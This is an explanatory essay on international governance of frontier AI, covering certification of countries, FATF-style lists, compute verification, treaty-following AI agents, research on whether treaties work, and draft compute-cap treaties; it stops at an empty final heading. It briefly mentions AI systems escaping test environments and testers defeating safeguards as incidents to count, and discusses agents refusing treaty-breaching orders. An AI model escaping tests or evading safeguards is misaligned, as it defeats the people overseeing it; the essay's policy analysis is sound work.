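Suppose that most governments accept inspection and A refuses. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to pressure A that became known as jurisdictional certification. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, leaving companies to national regulators. Its inspectors would check whether a country has adequate rules for frontier AI and enforces them, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities.

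Certified countries would pass two kinds of law:

- an import ban on goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries
- export controls on inputs such as specialised chips to those countries

The organisation could make both laws a condition of certification. Governments usually struggle to coordinate sanctions because each would rather let others bear the cost of cutting off trade. Trager and colleagues point out that under this condition, a government that kept trading with A would lose its own certificate, so governments would instead have to coordinate to end the sanctions.

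In the running example, C would ban products that rely on A's models. B could no longer buy new chips if it rented its servers without restriction to developers in A while A was uncertified. A could regain access by regulating its developers. Those developers would have a reason to ask for regulation, because they would lose their foreign customers without it.

Leaving oversight of firms to national regulators also protects secrets. A's officials would see the model weights, while the international body would see A's laws, budgets and enforcement records. Poorer countries could ask it to monitor firms for them. However, the certificate's reliability depends on how honestly a government supervises companies it may want to protect.

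The import ban is the weaker half of the proposal. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on restricting imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, and a car designed with a foreign model's help raises the same problem. Customs officers could check a robot with a model inside, or a subscription to a model running abroad. For other products, they would have to trust the importer's paperwork. World Trade Organization rules also generally forbid treating like goods differently by country of origin. The rules allow exceptions for protecting life and for security, but A could argue that the ban was protectionism. Chip controls look much more practical, because few companies make advanced chips and several governments already license their export.

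The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out the military models that A wanted to exempt by reservation.

### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

One of the models for this proposal, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), works without a treaty. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers, are not binding under international law, but its roughly 40 members assess one another against them. Regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries.

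The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets its power from publishing two lists. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The "black list" names a very few countries, including North Korea and Iran, and the FATF calls on all countries to protect their banks against them. Because of national laws and its own caution, a bank in London that handles a payment from a listed country asks more questions, takes longer and charges more, or stops doing business there. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut flows of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

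Countries work hard to get off the list. South Africa was on it from February 2023 to October 2025, and changed its laws and increased its investigations to satisfy the assessors. An earlier list named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and all were off it by late 2006.

The FATF's country lists have two faults that an AI version would probably share. Listed countries complain that a group they never joined is judging them, and the 38 states that signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization would certainly object if a Western group graded their AI laws. The lists also fall mainly on weaker countries. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on who really owns companies, but it never appeared on a list. An AI list would probably have the same problem, because the countries that most need checking are too important to cut off.

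A list of countries subject to trade restrictions needs no ratification, so the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them could start one within months and turn it into a treaty later. A treaty would be fairer to the listed countries because it could give them a hearing, published criteria and a right of appeal.

### What inspectors can check about AI training

A certificate or a treaty limit is only as useful as the checks behind it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's claims, assuming that each might use all the resources of a state to cheat.

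| Claim | How others could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Our declared chips are in the declared data centres | Inspectors count chips and install cameras; later, chips report their own location | Chips that left the supply chain before the count |
| These data centres have not trained a model above the cap | Activity logs, repeat runs of sampled work, limits on connections between chips | Unexplained chip-hours, and runs spread over many sites |
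| You tested the same model that we use | Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved | A determined state may break the hardware |
| The model is not dangerous | Tests of its capabilities | The science of testing is immature |
| We have no secret chips | Sales records, interviews, whistleblowers | Nobody can prove it completely |

Inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments let them in. Most of the other methods need years of development. One of the more promising would put chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, which requires sending little data between groups, but the groups could not exchange the large updates that a big training run requires. Another method would attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to record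 what it does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

The logs have to be nearly complete. A data centre with 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second can perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a 30-day month. Under a cap of 10²⁵, its owner must account for more than 80% of the chips' time to rule out a violation in that month. But a cheat could spread a run over a year, in which the same chips can perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the owner must then account for more than 98.4% of their time. Ten such data centres could each leave slightly less than 10²⁵ operations unaccounted for and break the cap together, so the treaty would have to set a limit for the whole country.

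A run at that cap on 10,000 chips takes 11.6 days, so an inspector who came on one fixed day each quarter would catch it in progress about one time in eight. Daley notes that if inspectors detect a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of it but gets no warning. These are reasons to prefer continuous records to occasional visits.

Daley's main objection is that better checks can make agreement harder. Logs that prove compliance also reveal how fast a laboratory works, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve the military, and AI tools can extract more from the same data every year. A government that fears this will restrict access. That leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and these renew the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a ban on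 nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Daley proposes joint testing before negotiating positions harden, to measure both what each method detects and what it leaks.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) are more pessimistic in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They argue that some verification problems may have no technical solution, and they find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious argument against a cap, but it matters less for the weaker agreement Daley considers, in which states may keep developing AI but must declare large training runs in advance.

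Members of a treaty written now could credibly commit to counting chips and declaring large training runs, and perhaps to keeping known data centres below a cap. They could not credibly guarantee that no member has dangerous AI, because better algorithms make any cap less effective over time and a model can gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without new training. A treaty that defined compliance as "no dangerous models" would have the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, whose ban is widely accepted but cannot be verified.

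### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building compliance into the AI systems themselves. States would deploy agents that follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. If the treaty protected hospitals and an official in A ordered an agent to break into the hospital in D, the agent would refuse. Other governments would need less access to A's daily operations, and a change of government in A would not change how the agents behave.

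The proposal covers agents that states use, so it would not have stopped the criminal in C. It also depends on engineering that nobody has finished. Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of work could probably make the models of their time refuse to violate agreements, but that doing the same with much more capable models might be extremely difficult.

Even a perfectly obedient agent has to interpret the treaty. Suppose the hospital shares a server with D's defence ministry, and A orders its agent to attack the server. The agent has to judge whether the treaty protects a hospital's data on a military machine. Governments disagree about such questions in good faith, and agents would probably favour the reading of the state that trained them. The decision is harder if D has already broken the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty in response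 to a material breach, so A's agent would also have to decide whether D's conduct was serious enough to justify suspension.

*Treaty-Following AI* discusses two solutions. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, or the treaty could have its own rules and its own tribunal. The Vienna rules leave room for the dispute between A and D over "deployment". A tribunal would give one answer for everyone, but it might take months, and the agent has to act or refuse immediately.

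The treaty could require agents to refuse whenever its meaning is unclear and leave the tribunal to settle the point for future cases. Military commanders would dislike this, since an opponent could paralyse their agents by creating doubtful situations, such as moving servers into hospitals. The parties would have to agree on how much doubt justifies a refusal, and test the agents against the same set of disputed cases before deployment. D would also need to know that A is using the agents that passed, which requires hardware that is secure against a state. Engineers have not yet built it.

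## What research finds about whether treaties work

The Montreal Protocol almost eliminated the chemicals it covers, while the Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme as a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters and opponents of an AI treaty can each pick the precedent that suits them. A more reliable method is to check, across many countries and treaties, whether states behave differently after they join.

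### Fifty-three treaties on one scale

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine, and they supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

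The studies measured different things, such as child labour, emissions and the value of trade. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 10%, with a standard error of 5%, the Z-statistic is 2. Chance alone would produce a result that far from zero only about one time in 20. A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so trade treaties may have scored higher partly because economists can study thousands of pairs of trading countries over decades.

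The table gives the results by policy field. The treaty counts come from *More harm than good*, an article on the research in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

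Even for trade treaties, economists disagree about the size of the effect. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. Some are negative, but together they suggest that World Trade Organization membership raises trade between members by about 23%.

Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. They also concede that the research on many treaties is not good enough to detect a benefit.

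Hoffman and colleagues compared four features meant to hold states to their promises: information sharing, outside oversight, a complaints procedure and enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a penalty. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

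For AI, the finding suggests that inspections and reports achieve little unless a penalty can follow. But only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The study's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, at least shows that the comparison was planned in advance, so the researchers did not pick it for its striking result.

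Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also did better. Those from the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman think large consensus negotiations weaken the text. But the OECD and the WTO mostly deal with economic subjects, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forum from that of the subject.

The effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing. Hoffman wrote for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders that the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. The researchers infer that publicity and contact between governments during the negotiations matter more than the legal duty. If so, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, with 21 signatures and one ratification, may already have had most of its effect.

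### Signing what they would do anyway

The effects may also appear early because states sign treaties when they are already changing their behaviour for other reasons.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised this problem in reply to scholars who had found that states keep most treaties without the threat of punishment. Those scholars blamed breaches mainly on vague texts, weak administrations and unexpected events, and recommended help and discussion over penalties. Downs and colleagues told a story about a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

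Governments also choose which treaties they join. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

Their model has two countries with tariffs of 100%, which agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a number of periods. The threat works if

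*G* ≤ *B* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δⁿ*)

where *G* is the gain from cheating for one period, *B* is what the treaty is worth to the cheat in each period, *n* is the length of the punishment, and *δ* is the value of the next period relative to this one. Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then cost the cheat 1.85 times *B*, and permanent punishment costs 19 times *B*. Two periods are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%. The deepest cut that even permanent punishment can protect is 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

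von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the argument on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The data cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier estimated that, with other differences held constant, signing makes a restriction up to 27 percentage points less likely.

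But von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about four years before they signed. The Fund usually urges countries to accept the article once they have removed their restrictions, so signatories would tend to have fewer restrictions than other countries even if signing had no effect. After allowing for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein put the effect of signing at 13 percentage points and concluded that the legal commitment itself had little power.

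Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both influence which states join and constrain those that do. Breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, so only governments that expect to comply will sign, and in a later crisis they will try harder than others to comply. Governments may also remove restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the change.

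Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection. The correction lowered the estimated effect from 16.4 points to 12.9, so selection explained only 3.5 of the 14 points between the two original estimates. Most of the rest came from other modeling choices. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, the effect was again close to Simmons's first figure. But this method can match states only on measured characteristics, so it does not fully resolve von Stein's point about hidden differences.

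Chilton and Posner (2018) explain in *Treaties and Human Rights* that ratifications and human rights scores both tend to change gradually from year to year, so researchers who ignore these trends may credit a treaty with an improvement it did not cause.

### A few deep members or many shallow ones

Treaties with stricter duties tend to attract fewer members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that, without a world government, a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. Stricter duties make leaving more attractive because they burden members more, while outsiders still get most of the benefits. In Barrett's models, large memberships are usually stable only when countries have little to gain from cooperating, so governments often have to choose between a treaty with a few members that do a lot and one with many members that do little.

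An invented example shows how this might work when a few countries matter most. Two large countries each host 40% of the world's frontier AI development, and ten small ones host 2% each. Each country can adopt a light duty, such as testing models, or a deep one, such as a strict cap on training. The next table shows how much they gain or lose per period for each percentage point of development under a duty.

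| | Light duty | Deep duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the country that hosts it | 0.1 | 1 |
| Benefit to each large country | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Benefit to each small country | 0.025 | 0.1 |

A large country will adopt the light duty even without a treaty, because it gains 6 from its own restraint and bears a burden of 4. It will not adopt the deep duty alone, because it would gain 28 and bear a burden of 40. A small country will adopt neither duty alone.

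| Arrangement | Each large country | Each small country | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| Light duty, all twelve join | 11 | 2.3 | 45 |
| Deep duty, only the large countries join | 16 | 8 | 112 |
| Deep duty, all twelve join | 30 | 8 | 140 |

The light treaty with twelve members would have an excellent record of compliance, but it adds only 9 units to what the large countries would achieve without it. The deep treaty between the two large countries adds 76 but is much more fragile. If one of them secretly went back to the light duty while the other kept its cap, the cheater would get 30 units instead of 16. That gain of 14 is 1.75 times the 8 units per period that the treaty is worth to each country, so a two-period punishment would be just enough to deter cheating.

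Small countries would have to be paid or pressed to join the deep treaty, because each saves 1.8 by staying out. The large countries together gain 28 if all ten small countries join, so they could pay the 18 needed. The Montreal Protocol's fund works in roughly this way.

Because frontier AI development is concentrated, a treaty among a few countries is more worthwhile than it would be for climate change, but only if development stays where it is. If more than a seventh of the capped work moved to the small countries and the costs stayed the same, each large country would be better off with no treaty. Controls on chip exports might matter more here than getting more countries to sign.

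### The tobacco convention

In May 2003, the World Health Organization's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control to reduce smoking. It covers taxes, advertising, health warnings and smoke-free places, and nearly every country has joined. It leaves most of the detail to national laws, as a framework convention on AI probably would.

Fifteen years later, researchers still lacked good public data for judging the tobacco treaty's effect. Some figures were model estimates, some were owned by companies, and the rest were scattered among national statistical offices. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* provides a usable dataset.

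Hoffman and other researchers used such data in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019). They already knew that measures such as taxes reduce smoking. They wanted to know whether adopting a treaty had changed anything, so they used two methods:

- An interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before 2003 and looks for a break in its level or slope.
- An event model, which uses the earlier years to forecast consumption without the treaty and compares the forecast with what people smoked.

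World cigarette consumption per adult was already falling, and neither method found a significant change in the rate of decline. Moving the date to the start of negotiations or to the tobacco convention's entry into force made no difference. But people in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes per adult per year than forecast, while those in low- and middle-income and Asian countries smoked over 500 more. Tobacco companies may have shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules, as AI developers might do with training.

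There is good reason to doubt that this design could detect the convention's effect. Governments passed tobacco laws gradually, and Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* that some of the convention's articles had been put into practice much more fully than others. A slow effect might not show up as a break in 2003. Because nearly every country joined, there is also hardly any control group. China accounts for 44% of the world's cigarette consumption, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption*, so consumption there can hide changes elsewhere.

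Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They studied 170 countries, excluding China, and focused on smokers under 25, who respond most to new measures, and people aged 45 to 59, who are most likely to quit. They compared the ten years after ratification with earlier trends in countries of similar income, and linked the convention to 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people who had quit. Smoking fell faster where governments also raised taxes substantially.

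Both studies can be right, since they measured different people and one counted cigarettes while the other counted smokers. But the later study cannot rule out selection, because a country may ratify when its public is already turning against smoking.

The convention has also helped governments in legal disputes. The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's strict packaging rules in arbitration and lost in 2016. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the convention as of paramount importance to Uruguay's defence. An AI treaty could similarly help a small country defend its safety-testing requirements against a claim from a foreign developer.

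### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies covers frontier AI, so any lesson for it is an analogy. The selection problem is the most transferable finding, because it affects any agreement that parties are free to refuse. The European Union, the only party to have ratified the Council of Europe's convention, already had the AI Act, so a good record there will not show that the convention works. To find out whether a pledge has changed a company's behavior, researchers would have to compare the company's testing before and after it signed with testing at similar companies that did not sign.

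Some evidence from health policy is discouraging for voluntary texts such as the Paris Declaration. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers. Researchers interviewed people involved in four high-income countries after eleven months and again after four years. Both times, most reported that the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. The study explains this result using three conditions that Hoffman and a colleague had proposed for agreements with social aims: the parties need incentives to comply, institutions that promote compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups that push for action. The Paris Declaration clearly lacks such institutions.

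The success of trade treaties is a weaker guide to whether AI safety treaties would work. A country can retaliate against one cheating partner by raising tariffs, and exporters have a strong incentive to report cheating. A government cannot retaliate by making a model less safe for one country only, and the people at risk may not know that a developer skipped a test. Putting safety clauses into trade agreements might not help much either. Francois, Hoekman and colleagues (2022) studied trade agreements with clauses on labour, the environment and civil rights, using data on more than 180 countries, and found no consistent improvement in those areas from the clauses written so far, although some were binding.

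The case for penalties in an AI treaty therefore rests more on the theory of Downs and colleagues than on the two environmental treaties. But their theory assumes that the future is long enough for punishment to hurt. Suppose each large country in the example thinks there is a 50% chance in every period that somebody will gain a decisive lead, after which punishment no longer matters. The value of the next period then falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and a cheat who is permanently punished loses only 0.9 times the treaty's value per period, down from 19 times. The cheat loses about 7 units and gains 14, so the deep treaty collapses. Inspectors could restore it by detecting cheating sooner, because a cheat caught in a month gains less than one caught in a year.

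A treaty against rare disasters is also very hard to evaluate. If it halved the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI incident from 4% to 2%, the chance of a decade without one would rise from 66% to 82%. Such a decade would be likely either way, and a single disaster would not prove the treaty had failed. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as AI systems escaping test environments, outside testers defeating safeguards and developers reporting incidents late. They would need to start counting these before the treaty took effect, or they would have the same trouble as the researchers who studied tobacco.

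## Draft treaties for frontier AI compared

None of the treaties in those studies limits the training of AI models, but several researchers have drafted agreements that would. An early draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban models that take more than a fixed amount of computation to train. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues ended their review of such proposals with their own, a conditional AI safety treaty that would let training continue until government safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable.

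The strictest draft came that November from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would halt frontier training immediately, for decades if necessary. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

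The conditional treaty is a list of recommended provisions, while the other two drafts have numbered articles. The thresholds in the table are in arithmetic operations per training run.

| | Compute cap, Miotti | Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Any state; two ratifications are enough | Must include the US and China | As many states as possible, led by the US and China |
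| Main duty | Ban the largest models and regulate the next tier | Audit large models and pause those with unacceptable risk | Ban large training runs, monitor medium ones, restrict research |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ for the ban, 10²¹ for regulation | A figure that safety institutes would set | 10²⁴ for the ban, 10²³ for further training of existing models, 10²² for monitoring |
| Companies | National law binds them | Audits, and cloud providers must check their customers | National law binds them; they keep their chips under monitoring |
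| Reservations | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Gaps and updates | Yearly conference, later an agency | Safety institutes revise the threshold | A technical body revises limits; the US or China can veto |
| Inspection | States report hardware and negotiate access for investigators | Routine or challenge inspections | Continuous monitoring, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year per country |
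| Response to breach | Reports to the UN Security Council; negotiation | States must enforce a pause; no measures against a state that refuses | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Exit | Six months' notice, with reasons | No provision | Twelve months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters |

### The 2023 compute cap

Miotti's draft has 14 articles and borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and from another 2023 blueprint. Each state must prohibit developing, transferring, possessing or using any model, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers of models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations must show they follow safeguards such as outside audits. States must also ban human-level AI regardless of how much computation it takes, and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run.

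Miotti's ban on possession and use would apply to models that already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and everyone would have to stop using them. The MIRI draft lets people keep using such models and bans only further large-scale training.

Miotti's definition of an operation also leaves a loophole, because it counts only calculations on 32-bit numbers. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so they could argue that hardly any of a training run counts. The MIRI draft counts the higher of the total operations and their 16-bit equivalent.

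The parties would review the cap every year in Geneva, but the draft has no voting rule for changing it. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two states with no frontier developers could bring it into force.

The drafters also disagree about where to set the computation threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires, so every figure is a guess. Drafters choose lower figures out of caution and higher ones for political reasons.

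### A pause when safety institutes object

The conditional treaty began as an opinion article for *Time* magazine in 2024, according to Barten, in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the announcement by one of its three authors. It works in four steps:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the computation threshold.
2. When a developer trains above it, the institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
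3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
4. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses.

Ideally the rules would cover military models too. They would also not exempt an international laboratory, which several other proposals would allow to train above the cap.

Scholefield and colleagues do not specify who decides if the institutes disagree. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which suggests that one unconvinced institute can hold up the model. But the duty to pause arises only when the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that an institute with doubts has to persuade the others.

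In practice, the institute in the developer's own country would have most of the power. The review notes that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to rely on its results. Country A's institute would then judge A's developer for everyone, including the hospital in D, while answering to a government that may want the developer to win. China has no single official institute, and researchers have identified five bodies that share the work.

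A hypothetical example shows how much the voting rule matters. Seven institutes test a model independently, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one.

| Who can order a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| The home institute alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one institute | 99.8% | 52% |
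| Any two institutes | 98% | 15% |
| A majority of four | 71% | 0.3% |
| All seven together | 3% | Almost none |

Real institutes would use similar tests and miss some of the same dangers, so adding institutes would help less than these figures suggest. Still, a rule that lets any two institutes order a pause of perhaps 60 days, and requires a majority to extend it, looks much better than leaving the decision to the home institute, though it would sometimes delay a safe model by two months.

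The institutes would also need to agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk. The British institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A developer could therefore contest almost any pause. The treaty would let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. If the treaty made safety cases compulsory, the developer would have to prove this, and could no longer go ahead by default when the panel was divided.

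### The MIRI draft: training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues do not think that tests can identify when to stop. They argue that developers cannot reliably make a superintelligent system act as intended with current methods, and that such a system could cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about how likely this is, but consider even a 10% chance unacceptable.

One 15-article draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Before a run between 10²² and that limit, a state must report the code, the data and the expected computation to a Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, a rule that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also contains. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.

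The controls on chips are meant to make these limits enforceable. The draft requires states to declare and monitor any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training on them at realistic speeds would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the ban in about two years. A university in Brazil that trained a model on 16 H100s for eight days would therefore need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, even though its cluster would be too small to require monitoring.

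States would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find their large clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and would have to update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors cannot verify. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the agreement's council could cap yearly chip production.

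The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's appendix, where the drafters expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but clusters of close to 16 chips only in the second year. Separate deadlines for each cluster size would solve the problem.

The draft limits research because compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence for the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and an estimate that the transformer architecture alone gave a 7.2-fold gain. If the agreement took effect two years after the draft, with efficiency tripling each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ using 2025 methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

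The draft therefore restricts research on training general-purpose models more efficiently, on spreading training across many sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as either "controlled", meaning governments would monitor it, or "prohibited", meaning nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable.

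A ban on publishing would be hard to enact in the United States. The closest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide. If a court struck down a similar law on AI, the United States would still be bound by the agreement and would be in breach of it.

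### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement, although the two could admit others. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

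The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections. Once the council approves one, the state must open the site within 24 hours, but China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft gives the two powers their own verification programmes and all the technical body's data, which would help each to spot cheating by the other, but neither could use the treaty to force an inspection of the other's sites.

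*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives other countries more say than the two-member version, in which the United States and China can amend the agreement for everyone else. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can approve an inspection by majority vote. Every party also has a vote in an annual conference that adopts the budget and the annexes. This arrangement is slower but gives other countries a reason to regard the rules as theirs.

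### Outsiders, force and exit

The draft pressures non-members mainly by restricting their supply of chips. Members may not normally sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though non-members could still rent monitored chips remotely. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, just as it could not join the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States.

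If a state or company still pursued superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. These actions must be proportionate and a last resort, and may not be used for territorial conquest or regime change. Members promise not to retaliate against one another for taking them.

This article has the weakest legal basis. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed of the threat justifies acting first, but many governments reject such a broad reading of self-defence. A state outside the agreement has also not consented to it, so the agreement cannot remove that state's right to fight back.

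The article threatening force could invalidate the whole treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids the whole of any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may contract out of, and the International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Scher and colleagues considered leaving the threat implicit, as similar agreements often do, but kept it because they see deterrence as essential. A safer draft would let members impose sanctions and refer the case to the Security Council, and would leave any use of force to existing law.

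A member can withdraw for "extraordinary events" with 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines, and afterwards it remains a possible target. These terms close the loophole that North Korea used, but they would also discourage governments from joining, because they leave little real way out.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign. They sketch a hypothetical route in six stages:

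1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospital networks and other critical systems.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used, while other countries make commitments of their own.
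4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the pause to work on alignment, unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence using the solutions.

Part of the second stage may have begun. The United States and China agreed on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents after a summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Indian Express. But Robert Trager, who helped devise the certification scheme for countries, sees little hope for now that the two will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of development. His December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* proposes a new body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that set standards for global finance. Its standards would bind developers only in countries that adopted them into law.

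### Objections and replies

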